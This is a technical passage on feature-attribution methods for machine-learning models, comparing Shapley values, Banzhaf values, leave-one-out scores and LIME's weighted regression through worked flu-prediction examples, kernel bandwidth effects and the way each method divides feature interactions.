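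In *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) object that efficiency requires weights that come from counting orders. A model receives a person's sex and age together, so they see no reason why (man, 40) should differ from (40, man), or why the order should matter for importance. They also quote the standard defence that efficiency checks whether the accounting is complete. This matters if someone uses the scores as numbers, for example with a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. If a customer's premium is 200 above the average, scores that add up to 150 or 300 explain the difference poorly.

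*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) gives a more recent defence of efficiency, treating an attribution as a decomposition of the prediction. On that view, efficiency means that the scores reconstruct the prediction exactly, and without it Shapley's characterisation is lost. But this defence assumes that an explanation should be a decomposition.

In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) consider efficiency a natural requirement when the aim is to divide something fairly, but not when the aim is to describe a player's prospects in a certain role. Explanations serve both purposes. A bank that has to account for a score of 620 needs to divide it among the features, while an engineer who wants to know how much a feature tends to move the output needs an average effect, and these effects don't have to add up to the total.

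### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value is that average effect in its simplest form. It takes the marginal contributions of feature i to all 2^(d−1) subsets of the other features and weights them equally. The entries are therefore

A_{i,S} = 1/2^(d−1) if i is in S

A_{i,S} = −1/2^(d−1) if i is not in S

| | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
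| Prediction v | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | |
| Banzhaf, fever (1) | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0.425 |
| Banzhaf, cough (2) | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.325 |
| Banzhaf, headache (3) | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.025 |

The scores add up to 0.775, which is 0.025 short of the change in the prediction. The column for the full set adds up to 3/4 instead of 1, and the column for fever and cough to 1/4 instead of 0.

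The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting, where it measures how often a member's vote turns a defeat into a victory. Suppose the flu model answered yes for any probability above 0.5 and no otherwise. Adding fever would change the answer for two of the four subsets of the other features, cough alone and cough with headache, so fever's Banzhaf value would be 0.5. Karczmarz and colleagues consider this easy interpretation a major advantage over the Shapley value. By one common measure, the Banzhaf value is also the semivalue least sensitive to errors in v.

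The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency. If we merge two features into one, so that they are always hidden or intact together, the merged feature's score equals the sum of the two original scores. Suppose we merge fever and cough. The prediction is then 0.1 with nothing intact, 0.8 with only the merged feature, 0.1 with only headache and 0.9 with both. The merged feature adds 0.7 without headache and 0.8 with it, so its Banzhaf value is the average, 0.75, which equals the sum of the original Banzhaf values, 0.425 + 0.325. The Shapley value lacks this property. The merged feature's Shapley value is also 0.75, because the two values agree whenever there are only two features, but the original Shapley values of fever and cough add up to 0.767.

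Adding the matrix rows for fever and cough shows why this works. In every column whose subset contains exactly one of them, 1/4 and −1/4 cancel. In the other columns, the entries double to 1/2 or −1/2, which are the Banzhaf entries for two features. The same argument holds for any d, because twice 1/2^(d−1) is 1/2^(d−2), the size of the entries for d−1 features.

Merging features until only one is left does not prove that the Banzhaf value is efficient, because merging two features can change the scores of the others. When fever and cough merge, headache's Banzhaf value rises from 0.025 to 0.05, which makes up the missing 0.025. Casajus (2010) writes in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* that the Banzhaf value preserves the merging players' total when two players merge, whereas the Shapley value preserves it when all players merge into one.

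He also proved that the Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies 2-efficiency and a stronger dummy property, under which a player who adds the same amount to every group gets exactly that amount. The theorem assumes neither additivity nor symmetry. Earlier characterisations included symmetry as an axiom, but Casajus found that 2-efficiency already implies as much symmetry as they needed. Because these two axioms are enough to determine the Banzhaf value, uniqueness alone is no reason to prefer the Shapley value.

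2-efficiency is useful when the division into features is somewhat arbitrary, as with the patches of an image or a measurement recorded twice. Kumar and colleagues criticise Shapley values for how they treat a duplicated feature. A flu model that uses only temperature and cough can illustrate their criticism. It predicts 0.1 given neither feature, 0.3 given temperature alone, 0.2 given cough alone and 0.8 given both. Suppose we then record the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and use conditional removal, so that either reading reveals the other.

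| | Temperature, recorded once | Cough | Temperature, recorded twice (total) | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.367 |
| Banzhaf | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The second thermometer scale adds no information, but under the Shapley value it moves cough ahead of temperature. The Banzhaf value keeps temperature's total at 0.4, as 2-efficiency requires, but it raises cough to 0.4, so the scores now add up to 0.8 although the prediction changes by only 0.7. The duplicate affects both values, so someone who suspects duplicates in the data should group them first.

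### More than a matter of scale

A common argument for dropping efficiency is that it only normalises the scores. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) reports that researchers often regard it as redundant when only the ranking matters. The flu example seems to support this. Each Shapley score is 0.0083 higher than the Banzhaf score, a third of the missing 0.025. In any model with three features, the difference between the two values is the same for every feature, so they rank the features identically.

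With four features, the Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank features differently. Suppose the prediction with only feature 1 present is 0.3 higher than with only feature 2 present. When exactly one of the other two features is also present, the prediction is 0.2 higher with feature 2 than with feature 1, and when both are present, the two predictions are equal. Feature 1's Shapley value is then 0.033 higher than feature 2's, but its Banzhaf value is 0.025 lower. Because the order is reversed, no common shift or positive rescaling can turn one explanation into the other.

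A semivalue's totals determine all its weights. *WeightedSHAP* (2022), which proposes explaining predictions with semivalues that need not satisfy efficiency, includes a theorem that two semivalues with the same total for every v are identical. Requiring efficiency therefore also determines how much small, medium and large subsets count, which can affect the ranking.

### One matrix for each subset size

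Since a semivalue is an average over subset sizes, we can split its matrix by size too. Let A^(k) be the matrix that produces m_i(k), a feature's average marginal contribution to subsets of exactly k other features. There are C(d−1, k) such subsets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The entries of A^(k) are

1/C(d−1, k) if i is in S and |S| = k + 1

−1/C(d−1, k) if i is not in S and |S| = k

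and 0 otherwise. A^(0) is the matrix of include-one and A^(d−1) is that of leave-one-out. Dubey and colleagues proved that every semivalue for a fixed number of players is a mixture of these parts, with only one possible set of weights:

A = Σ_k w_k A^(k)

For the Shapley value, w_k = 1/d, because a feature is equally likely to take any position in a random order. For the Banzhaf value, w_k = C(d−1, k)/2^(d−1), the share of subsets of the other d−1 features that have size k. With three features, the weights are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for Shapley and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) for Banzhaf. Fever's averages of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 then give a Shapley value of 0.433 and a Banzhaf value of 0.425.

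The two sets of weights are close for three features but far apart for twenty:

| Other features intact | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 20% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 4 to 6 | 15% | 8.1% | 0% |
| 7 to 12 | 30% | 83.3% | 0% |
| 13 to 15 | 15% | 8.1% | 0% |
| 16 to 18 | 15% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 19 | 5% | 0.0002% | 100% |

The Shapley value gives each of the 20 subset sizes 5% of the total weight. The Banzhaf value gives 17.6% to each of the two middle sizes, 9 and 10, because most subsets contain about half of the other features. There are 92,378 subsets of size 9 and one empty subset. Because the Shapley value weights the sizes equally, the contribution to the empty subset counts 92,378 times as much as the contribution to any single subset of size 9.

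Both values can also be written as the average marginal contribution of feature i when each of the other features is kept with some probability t. Fixing t at 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, and drawing it uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value. Leave-one-out is the case t = 1. Dubey and colleagues showed that every semivalue has this form for some distribution of t, provided that adding a feature that never matters leaves the other scores unchanged. Weighted Banzhaf values fix t at a number other than 1/2, and Beta Shapley values draw it from a beta distribution, which can favour small or large subsets.

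In an explanation, the choice of weights determines which altered inputs the model has to handle well. With 20 features, a Banzhaf value depends almost entirely on inputs with about half of the features hidden. A Shapley value puts a fifth of its weight on contributions with at least 16 other features intact, where the input is close to the original, and another fifth on contributions with at most 3 intact, where little of the original is left. Leave-one-out stays closest to the real input, but it misses duplicated features.

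## LIME as a weighted regression and the matrix it implies

LIME does not start from marginal contributions. It fits a simple additive model to the predictions and uses that model's coefficients as scores. In the flu example, the additive model starts from a constant and adds a fixed amount for each intact feature:

v_S ≈ β_0 + Σ_{i in S} β_i

Four numbers cannot reproduce all eight predictions, because fever raises the prediction by 0.2 on its own and by 0.6 when cough is present. LIME therefore picks the numbers with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors:

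minimise Σ_S w(S) (β_0 + Σ_{i in S} β_i − v_S)²

The function w is the weighting kernel. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted the additive model to be most accurate close to the input, so their kernel gives large weights to subsets with most features intact and small weights to subsets with few. The formulas below use every subset exactly once, but the software samples subsets at random, and its sampling rule changes the effective weights.

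### Solving the regression

Let Z' be a table of zeros and ones with one row for each subset. Its first column contains only ones, for the constant. Each further column belongs to a feature and has a 1 where that feature is intact and a 0 where it is hidden. Let W be the diagonal matrix of the weights w(S). At the minimum, the derivative of the weighted sum with respect to every coefficient is zero, which gives d + 1 linear equations:

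(Z'ᵀWZ')β = Z'ᵀWv

The equation for the constant requires the weighted errors over all subsets to add up to zero. The equation for feature i requires the same over the subsets that contain i. The solution is

β = (Z'ᵀWZ')⁻¹Z'ᵀWv

and Lin and colleagues note that the inverse exists whenever every subset has a positive weight. Everything to the left of v depends only on the number of features and the kernel. It is a matrix with d + 1 rows, and its first row produces the constant β_0. An explanation needs only the scores of the features, so LIME drops the constant. The other d rows are the summary matrix A. LIME appears to train a new model for every prediction, but with a fixed kernel it multiplies v by the same matrix each time.

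In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) used the software to explain two functions and their sum, and the scores for the sum matched the sum of the scores up to sampling noise. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) proved the same linearity for text. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) derived an explicit formula in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* for the scores that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows.

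For text and images, LIME measures how far a subset is from the full input by the cosine distance between two rows of zeros and ones. This works out as D = 1 − √(|S|/d), and the default weights are exp(−8D²). With three features, the full set has a weight of 1, each pair 0.764, each single feature 0.240 and the empty set 0.0003. The regression then has this matrix:

| | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Score |
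|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction v | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | |
| LIME, fever (1) | −0.000 | 0.008 | −0.230 | −0.230 | 0.222 | 0.222 | −0.539 | 0.547 | 0.562 |
| LIME, cough (2) | −0.000 | −0.230 | 0.008 | −0.230 | 0.222 | −0.539 | 0.222 | 0.547 | 0.462 |
| LIME, headache (3) | −0.000 | −0.230 | −0.230 | 0.008 | −0.539 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.547 | 0.058 |

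The scores lie between the Banzhaf values (0.425, 0.325, 0.025) and the leave-one-out scores (0.7, 0.6, 0.1). The two largest entries in each row are for the full set and the pair without the feature. These two make up the leave-one-out comparison, which gets a little over half of the weight. The weights on the predictions with and without a feature are nearly opposite, but not exactly, so an irrelevant feature can get a little credit.

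The constant in this fit is −0.239, although the model predicts 0.1 with everything hidden. The empty set has almost no weight, so that prediction barely affects the fit. The three scores add up to 1.083, more than the actual change of 0.8 in the prediction. LIME's scores are slopes of a fitted model, and they don't have to add up to that change.

If the weights depend only on subset size, there is also a simple formula for the gap between two scores. Subtracting the equation for feature j from the equation for feature i cancels every subset that contains both or neither:

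φ_i − φ_j = Σ_T w(|T| + 1) (v_{T ∪ {i}} − v_{T ∪ {j}}) / Σ_T w(|T| + 1)

Here T runs over the subsets that contain neither i nor j. The gap is a weighted average of how much higher the prediction is with i than with j when the same other features are present. It does not depend on the weights of the empty set and the full set, so changing those weights shifts all scores by the same amount and cannot change the ranking.

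### The constant and the ridge penalty

Some versions of the regression leave out the constant. The additive model must then predict zero when everything is hidden, and the summary matrix becomes (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀW, where Z is Z' without its column of ones. The matrix is still fixed, but its rows no longer sum to zero. With equal weights, the flu scores change only slightly, to (0.413, 0.313, 0.013). The scores for "no flu" become (0.088, 0.188, 0.488), which makes headache the main evidence against flu. RISE produced the same artefact. A regression with a constant avoids it, because the constant absorbs the 1 in 1 − v_S.

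LIME's software also adds a ridge penalty, λΣβ_i², which pulls the scores towards zero. The penalty adds λ to the diagonal entries of Z'ᵀWZ' that belong to features. Since λ doesn't depend on v, the scores are still linear in v, but with a different A.

At the default λ = 1, the penalty has less effect when there is more data. If each of the eight subsets in the flu example enters the regression once, with weights exp(−8D²), the penalty reduces the scores to (0.231, 0.181, −0.021). Headache gets a negative score although it never lowers the prediction. The default sample for tables and text has 5,000 perturbed inputs, and if each of the eight subsets appears 625 times, the scores are (0.561, 0.461, 0.057), almost the same as without a penalty.

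Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on a linear model, with 5,000 samples per run. A penalty of 1 made no visible difference, while a penalty of 1,000 shrank the scores noticeably. They warn that the penalty starts to matter when the kernel is narrow, because most samples then have weights close to zero and the data have less influence on the fit relative to the penalty.

### Kernels that reproduce other summaries

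Covert and colleagues showed that several attribution methods are special cases of LIME's regression. When the regression has no penalty, the following weights produce summaries from the earlier sections. Here s is the number of intact features.

| Weight of a subset with s intact features | Resulting summary |
|---|---|
| The same for every subset | Banzhaf value |
| t^s (1 − t)^(d−s) | Weighted Banzhaf value with probability t |
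| Positive only for s ≥ d − 1 | Leave-one-out |
| Positive only for s ≤ 1 | Include-one |
| (d − 1) / [C(d, s) s (d − s)], infinite for s = 0 and s = d | Shapley value |

For leave-one-out and include-one, the regression fits the predictions exactly, because it has d + 1 coefficients and d + 1 predictions to match. Leave-one-out gives nonzero weight only to the full set and the subsets missing one feature. β_i is then the prediction for the full set minus the prediction without feature i, which is the leave-one-out score. Include-one follows in the same way from the empty set and the single-feature subsets.

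Hammer and Holzman proved the result for equal weights in 1992. With equal weights, each feature is intact in half of the subsets, independently of the others. The features are therefore uncorrelated, so each regression coefficient is the average outcome with the feature minus the average outcome without it. For feature i, this difference is the average of v_{S ∪ {i}} − v_S over all subsets S of the other features, which is the Banzhaf value. The same argument shows that weights that correspond to keeping each feature independently with probability t give a weighted Banzhaf value.

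If the regression has a constant term, no kernel can make LIME reproduce RISE. Adding 1 to every prediction changes only the constant term, so each row of A sums to zero, while each row of RISE's matrix sums to 1.

### The Shapley kernel and its infinite weights

Charnes and colleagues derived the Shapley value from a weighted regression in 1988. Lundberg and Lee applied the idea to model explanations in 2017 with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets. They criticised LIME's kernel as heuristic and replaced it with one that makes the regression return Shapley values.

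The kernel's formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set. One can think of both weights as a very large number M. As M grows, any error on these two subsets becomes more and more expensive, and in the limit the additive model must match both predictions exactly:

β_0 = v_∅ and β_0 + Σ_i β_i = v_full

Subtracting the first constraint from the second gives efficiency, which fixes the sum of the attributions. The regression on the remaining subsets, which have finite weights, then determines each feature's share of that sum.

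In the flu example, the Shapley kernel gives each of the six subsets between the empty and the full set a weight of 1/3. If M is also 1/3, all subsets have the same weight, so the scores are the Banzhaf values, which add up to 0.775. With M = 10, the scores add up to 0.7989. With infinite M, they are the Shapley values, (0.433, 0.333, 0.033), which add up to 0.8. All three scores rise by the same amount as M grows, which follows from the gap formula.

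The gap formula also explains why this kernel works for any number of features. In the Shapley matrix from the previous section, the gap between features i and j gives each subset T with t other features a weight of

t!(d − t − 2)!/(d − 1)!

The Shapley kernel for subsets of size t + 1 is this number times (d − 1)/d. That factor is the same for every T, so it cancels in the gap formula, and the regression scores have the same gaps as the Shapley values. The constraints also give them the same total. The gaps and the total together determine the scores, so the regression returns the Shapley values.

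The Shapley kernel and LIME's kernel weight subsets very differently. With 20 features, the Shapley kernel gives a subset with one intact feature 48,620 times the weight of a subset with ten, and it gives the same high weight to a subset with one hidden feature. LIME's weights rise steadily with the number of intact features. This fits the aim of staying close to the input, but it loses efficiency and the Shapley value's equal treatment of subset sizes.

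### The exponential kernel between two limits

The exponential kernel used by Lin and colleagues is

w(S) = exp(−D²/σ²), with D = 1 − √(|S|/d)

The parameter σ² controls its width. To compute the regression matrix without listing all subsets, they use three sums: a₀ is the total weight of all subsets, a₁ the total weight of the subsets that contain a given feature, and a₂ the total weight of those that contain a given pair. These fill the whole matrix Z'ᵀWZ', which has a₀ in the top left corner, a₁ in the rest of the first row, the rest of the first column and the rest of the diagonal, and a₂ everywhere else. Inverting it gives

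A_{i,S} = (w(S)/a₀) [(|S| − m)/V + (1_{i in S} − |S|/d)/c]

Here 1_{i in S} is 1 if S contains feature i and 0 otherwise, m and V are the mean and variance of the subset size with each subset counted in proportion to its weight, and c = (a₁ − a₂)/a₀. The first fraction is the same for every feature, so it shifts all the scores equally. The second depends on whether the feature is in S.

As σ² grows, all weights approach 1 and A approaches the Banzhaf matrix. Lin and colleagues found numerically, but did not prove, that A approaches the leave-one-out matrix as σ² shrinks towards zero.

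The proof compares the best fit with the leave-one-out solution, which has no error on the full set or on the subsets missing one feature. The leave-one-out solution's total weighted error therefore comes only from smaller subsets, and the best fit's total can be no larger. This means the best fit's squared error on a subset missing one feature is at most a constant times w_{d−2}/w_{d−1}, where w_s is the weight of a subset of size s. As the kernel narrows, this ratio goes to zero, and so does the error. The error on the full set goes to zero for the same reason, so the best fit must approach the leave-one-out solution.

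### How close the defaults are to Banzhaf

Lin and colleagues also computed A for LIME's default widths with 10, 15, 20 and 25 features, and found it almost identical to the Banzhaf matrix. If that is right, most people who run LIME without feature selection get something close to Banzhaf values.

However, the widths in their calculation don't match the software. They set σ² to 0.25 for images, 25 for text and 0.75√d for tables. The LIME documentation gives 0.25 and 0.75√d as widths, which the kernel squares. The code also takes a square root of the exponential, as one can see in DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries*, a wrapper that applies LIME to time series:

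√exp(−D²/width²) = exp(−D²/(2 × width²))

For images, a width of 0.25 therefore gives the weights exp(−8D²). For text, the default width is 25, but Mardaoui and Garreau report that the code first multiplies the cosine distance by 100. This is equivalent to a width of 0.25 on the original distance, so the weights are the same as for images. For tabular data, the software uses Euclidean distance, whose square is the number of hidden features. The table compares the two sets of weights on the flu example, without a ridge penalty.

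| Data | Weights in Lin and colleagues | Flu scores | Weights in the software | Flu scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | exp(−4D²) | 0.520, 0.420, 0.063 | exp(−8D²) | 0.562, 0.462, 0.058 |
| Text | exp(−0.04D²) | 0.426, 0.326, 0.026 | exp(−8D²) | 0.562, 0.462, 0.058 |
| Tables | exp(−1.33D²/√d) | 0.451, 0.351, 0.040 | exp(−0.89(1 − s/d)) | 0.462, 0.362, 0.033 |

The largest discrepancy is for text, where the published calculation makes LIME practically identical to the Banzhaf value and the software's weights do not.

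The conclusion holds well for tables, where each hidden feature multiplies the weight by the same factor, so the result is exactly a weighted Banzhaf value. The probability t of keeping a feature is 0.57 with three features, 0.52 with ten and 0.51 with twenty. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d) instead of 0.75√d, but with ten features this changes t by less than 0.01. These figures assume that all subsets are equally common in the sample, which is not how LIME samples tables.

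For images and text, how close the two matrices are depends on how one measures closeness. Lin and colleagues used the Frobenius norm of their difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Banzhaf matrix spreads its weight over so many subsets that its own Frobenius norm is only 0.20 with ten features and 0.009 with twenty. Any other matrix that spreads its weight widely will therefore look close to it by this measure.

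With the software's weights and ten features, the difference has a norm of 0.09. This is 46% of the norm of the Banzhaf matrix, though far smaller than the distance of about 4.5 between leave-one-out and Banzhaf. With twenty features, the difference is still 34% of the Banzhaf norm.

The two methods put most of their weight on subsets of similar sizes. Under LIME's weights, the average subset has 5.7 of 10 features intact, or 10.8 of 20, compared with exactly half under equal weights. The kernel gives more weight to each large subset, but there are so many medium-sized subsets that together they still carry most of the weight. For images and text, default LIME can therefore be described as similar to the Banzhaf value but somewhat closer to leave-one-out, especially when there are few features.

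### Bandwidth and vanishing scores

The kernel's width, or bandwidth, can make an important feature disappear from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, showed this with the function f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight other features that the function ignores. With a bandwidth of 1, LIME gave features 1 and 2 scores of about 11.4 and −4.1, even though the function depends equally on both. With a bandwidth of 0.53, feature 2's score was zero.

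This happens because LIME splits each feature's range in a table into four bins at the quartiles and counts a feature as intact if its perturbed value falls into the same bin as the original value. For a linear function, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's weighted average value inside that bin and its weighted average value outside it.

In this experiment, each sample's weight depended on its actual distance from the input. The weighted samples are centred near the input when the bandwidth is small and near the mean of the data when it is large. If the input and the mean lie on opposite sides of the bin's midpoint, the centre crosses that midpoint at some intermediate bandwidth. At that bandwidth, the two averages are equal and the score is zero whatever the coefficient.

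The default software avoids this failure because its weights depend only on how many features have left their bins. All values within a bin get the same weight, so for a linear function the bandwidth drops out of the formula. The default weights change only the matrix A, whereas the weights in the experiment also changed the entries of v.

Scores can still be zero for other functions. Suppose a model has two features, and the first raises the prediction by 0.1 when the second is hidden but lowers it by 0.1 when the second is intact. A weighted Banzhaf value gives the first feature a score of 0.1(1 − 2t), where the bandwidth determines t. The score is positive for t below one half, zero at one half and negative above it. A score of zero can therefore mean that opposite effects cancel at that bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau show a real document in which the word "came" had a negative score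 at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. The default bandwidth of 0.25 is not far from where the sign changes.

Very narrow kernels cause a different problem. *s-LIME* (Gaudel, 2022) explained a random forest trained on a wine dataset and found that all scores were zero at a kernel width of 0.1. Without a penalty, a narrow kernel should give leave-one-out scores. But at this width, an input with one changed feature has a weight of exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², and the ridge penalty outweighs it. Only the unchanged input still affects the fit, and a constant fits it perfectly, so every score is zero. In the same experiment, widening the kernel from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

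Neither Garreau and von Luxburg nor Mardaoui and Garreau knew of a principled way to choose the bandwidth. Anyone who relies on a LIME explanation should at least repeat it with a few different bandwidths. If a feature's sign or rank changes, the explanation depends on the kernel as much as on the model.

### Feature selection and the lasso

LIME stops being a linear summary when it selects features. Users often want a short explanation, so the software can choose a few features, refit the regression using only those, and give the rest a score of zero. For any fixed selection, the map from predictions to scores is still a matrix, with rows of zeros for the features left out. But the selection depends on the predictions, so the matrix A depends on v.

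The two flu models from the earlier section on linearity show how selecting features breaks linearity. Suppose LIME uses equal weights and keeps the two features with the largest scores. For the original model, it keeps fever and cough and returns (0.425, 0.325, 0). For the model that uses only headache, it returns (0, 0, 0.4). The average of these explanations is (0.213, 0.163, 0.2). If we average the two models' predictions first, the full regression gives (0.213, 0.163, 0.213). LIME then keeps fever and headache and sets cough to zero.

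According to the LIME documentation, LIME selects features by default. If the user asks for at most six features, LIME adds them one at a time (forward selection). Otherwise it fits all features first and keeps those with the largest coefficients. For tables the default limit is ten features, so selection only affects tables with more than ten columns. For images the limit is 100,000, which in practice keeps every superpixel. The standard picture highlights only five of them, but this doesn't affect the scores.

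The lasso is another way to select features. It adds a penalty λΣ|β_i| to the squared errors, which can make some coefficients exactly zero. With equal weights, it moves every score towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.05, the flu scores become (0.375, 0.275, 0). If LIME were still linear, doubling all predictions would double these scores to (0.75, 0.55, 0), but the lasso gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). The ridge penalty keeps LIME linear because it shrinks scores in proportion, so doubling the predictions doubles the scores.

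LIME can use the lasso to choose features before the final regression, and the KernelSHAP software offers a similar step. A KernelSHAP explanation with lasso selection can therefore give zero to a feature whose Shapley value is not zero, even if the software has evaluated every subset. In LIME, setting the feature selection option to "none" keeps all features and makes the summary linear again, unless the user has replaced ridge regression with a nonlinear method.

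## How each summary divides interactions and what it discards

A summary with only one score per feature has no separate score for the extra 0.4 that fever and cough contribute jointly in the flu example, so it adds part of that 0.4 to fever's score and part to cough's. Summaries differ mainly in how much they add to each score, which we can see by splitting the predictions into interaction terms.

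### Splitting the predictions into terms

The interaction term h_S is the part of the prediction that appears only when all features in S are present together. For a single feature, it is what the feature adds on its own. For a larger group, it is what remains of the group's prediction after subtracting the terms of all its smaller subsets, including the empty one. Written out in terms of the predictions, this is

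h_S = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v_T

For fever and cough, it gives 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. The full set of terms is:

| none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Adding up the terms of all subsets of S gives v_S again, so the terms contain the same information as v. Game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, show that with a fixed baseline, h_S is the sum of all terms in the model's Taylor expansion around the baseline that involve exactly the features in S.

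The terms describe v, so they depend on the removal method. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) considers the model x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1), where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is α. The model contains no interaction, and under marginal removal the pair's term is zero. Under conditional removal, the kept feature gives information about the removed one, and the pair's term is −4α.

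### Each member's share

A marginal contribution of feature i includes the term of a group containing i only if all the other members of the group are already present. Suppose the group has r members, and we keep each of the other features with probability t, as in a weighted Banzhaf value. The other r − 1 members are then all present with probability t^(r−1), so feature i gets that share of the term. Fever's score is

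0.2 + 0.4t + 0.1t²

Setting t to 0 gives the include-one value, 0.2. Setting it to 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, 0.425, and setting it to 1 gives the leave-one-out value, 0.7. Averaging over all t from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, 0.433, because the average of t^(r−1) is 1/r.

| Summary | Share of each member | Pair | Triple | Group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include-one | 0 if r > 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
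| Banzhaf | 1/2^(r−1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Shapley | 1/r | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average over t comes from the game theorist Guillermo Owen, whose multilinear extension gives the expected prediction as a function of the probabilities of keeping each feature. Marichal and Mathonet use this extension in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) to show that the average becomes the Banzhaf value if each feature has its own random probability, drawn independently of the others. The Shapley value uses one shared probability, so features tend to be present or absent together. Large groups are therefore complete more often, and their terms get more weight.

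*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes pure effects, which ignore interactions, from full effects, which include every term involving the feature. Pure effects correspond to include-one and full effects to leave-one-out. The Shapley value is a partial effect, which lies between pure and full.

Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should give a feature's own term entirely to that feature, divide an interaction only among the features involved, and distribute each interaction exactly once. Leave-one-out fails the last requirement because it gives a triple's full term to each of the three features. The Banzhaf value distributes all of a pair's term, but only three quarters of a triple's and 2% of a ten-feature group's. The last requirement amounts to efficiency for every term, so it will not persuade anyone who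 doubts efficiency.

These principles don't require an equal split either. Deng and colleagues find that integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's gradient between the baseline and the input, also satisfies them. It divides each Taylor term in proportion to the exponents, so for x₁²x₂ with a baseline of zero, feature 1 gets two thirds, whereas the Shapley value gives it half. Integrated gradients depends on the model's gradients, so no matrix applied to v can reproduce it.

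Group size matters a great deal in images. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed LIME on a detector that responds only if a whole shape is visible. If the shape covers r superpixels and the bandwidth is large, LIME gives each one a score of about 1/2^(r−1), the Banzhaf share, and all others about zero. They consider this sensible because the relevant superpixels get equal credit, but with eight superpixels each gets only 1/128 of the detector's output, compared with 1/8 under the Shapley value. A finer segmentation splits the shape into more superpixels and can therefore make the same detector look much less important.

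With three features and LIME's default weights for images, the matrix in the previous section gives the shares. Fever's share of the fever–cough term is the sum of its entries for the two subsets that contain both features, 0.222 + 0.547 = 0.769. Its share of the term for all three features is 0.547. Headache gets −0.539 + 0.547 = 0.008 of the fever–cough term, although it is not in that pair. This adds only 0.003 to headache's score of 0.058. With ten features, each member of a pair gets about 0.58 of the pair's term, and each feature outside the pair gets about 0.001. For tables, if every subset counts equally in the sample, the default weights give a weighted Banzhaf value, so features outside a term get no share of it.

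RISE leaks far more credit to features outside an interaction. For a term involving r features, it gives each of them 1/2^(r−1) of the term and every other feature half as much, 1/2^r. Headache's score of 0.375 comes almost entirely from this leaked credit and the constant 0.1 that the model predicts when every feature is hidden.

### When interactions cancel main effects

Kumar and colleagues invent an admissions model that uses only gender g and department d, each coded as 1 or −1:

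f(g, d) = g + d − 2gd

The model admits an applicant if the output is positive, which happens only when g and d have different signs. Suppose both features average zero, and we explain the rejection of a woman (g = 1) in department 1. With marginal removal, the prediction is 0 with both features hidden, 1 with only one intact and 0 with both intact. This is the exclusive-or pattern, in which the output is high only if exactly one feature is present. The terms are 1 for gender, 1 for department and −2 for the pair.

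| Summary | Gender | Department |
|---|---|---|
| Include-one | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | −1 | −1 |

The decision depends on gender, but the Shapley and Banzhaf values are both zero because each feature's own term of 1 cancels its half of the pair's −2. The other two summaries correctly measure different effects. Revealing gender raises the prediction if the department is hidden and lowers it if the department is known. An auditor who saw only the Shapley values could conclude that the model ignores gender.

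Similar cancellation occurs in a model trained on real data. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict from the hour and the light level whether an office was occupied. For one input, the prediction was 0.24 with both features hidden, 0.40 with only light known, 0.25 with only the hour known and 0.01 with both known. Light therefore adds 0.16 when the hour is hidden and subtracts 0.24 when it is known. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −0.04, which makes light look almost irrelevant.

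### Differences that leave the scores unchanged

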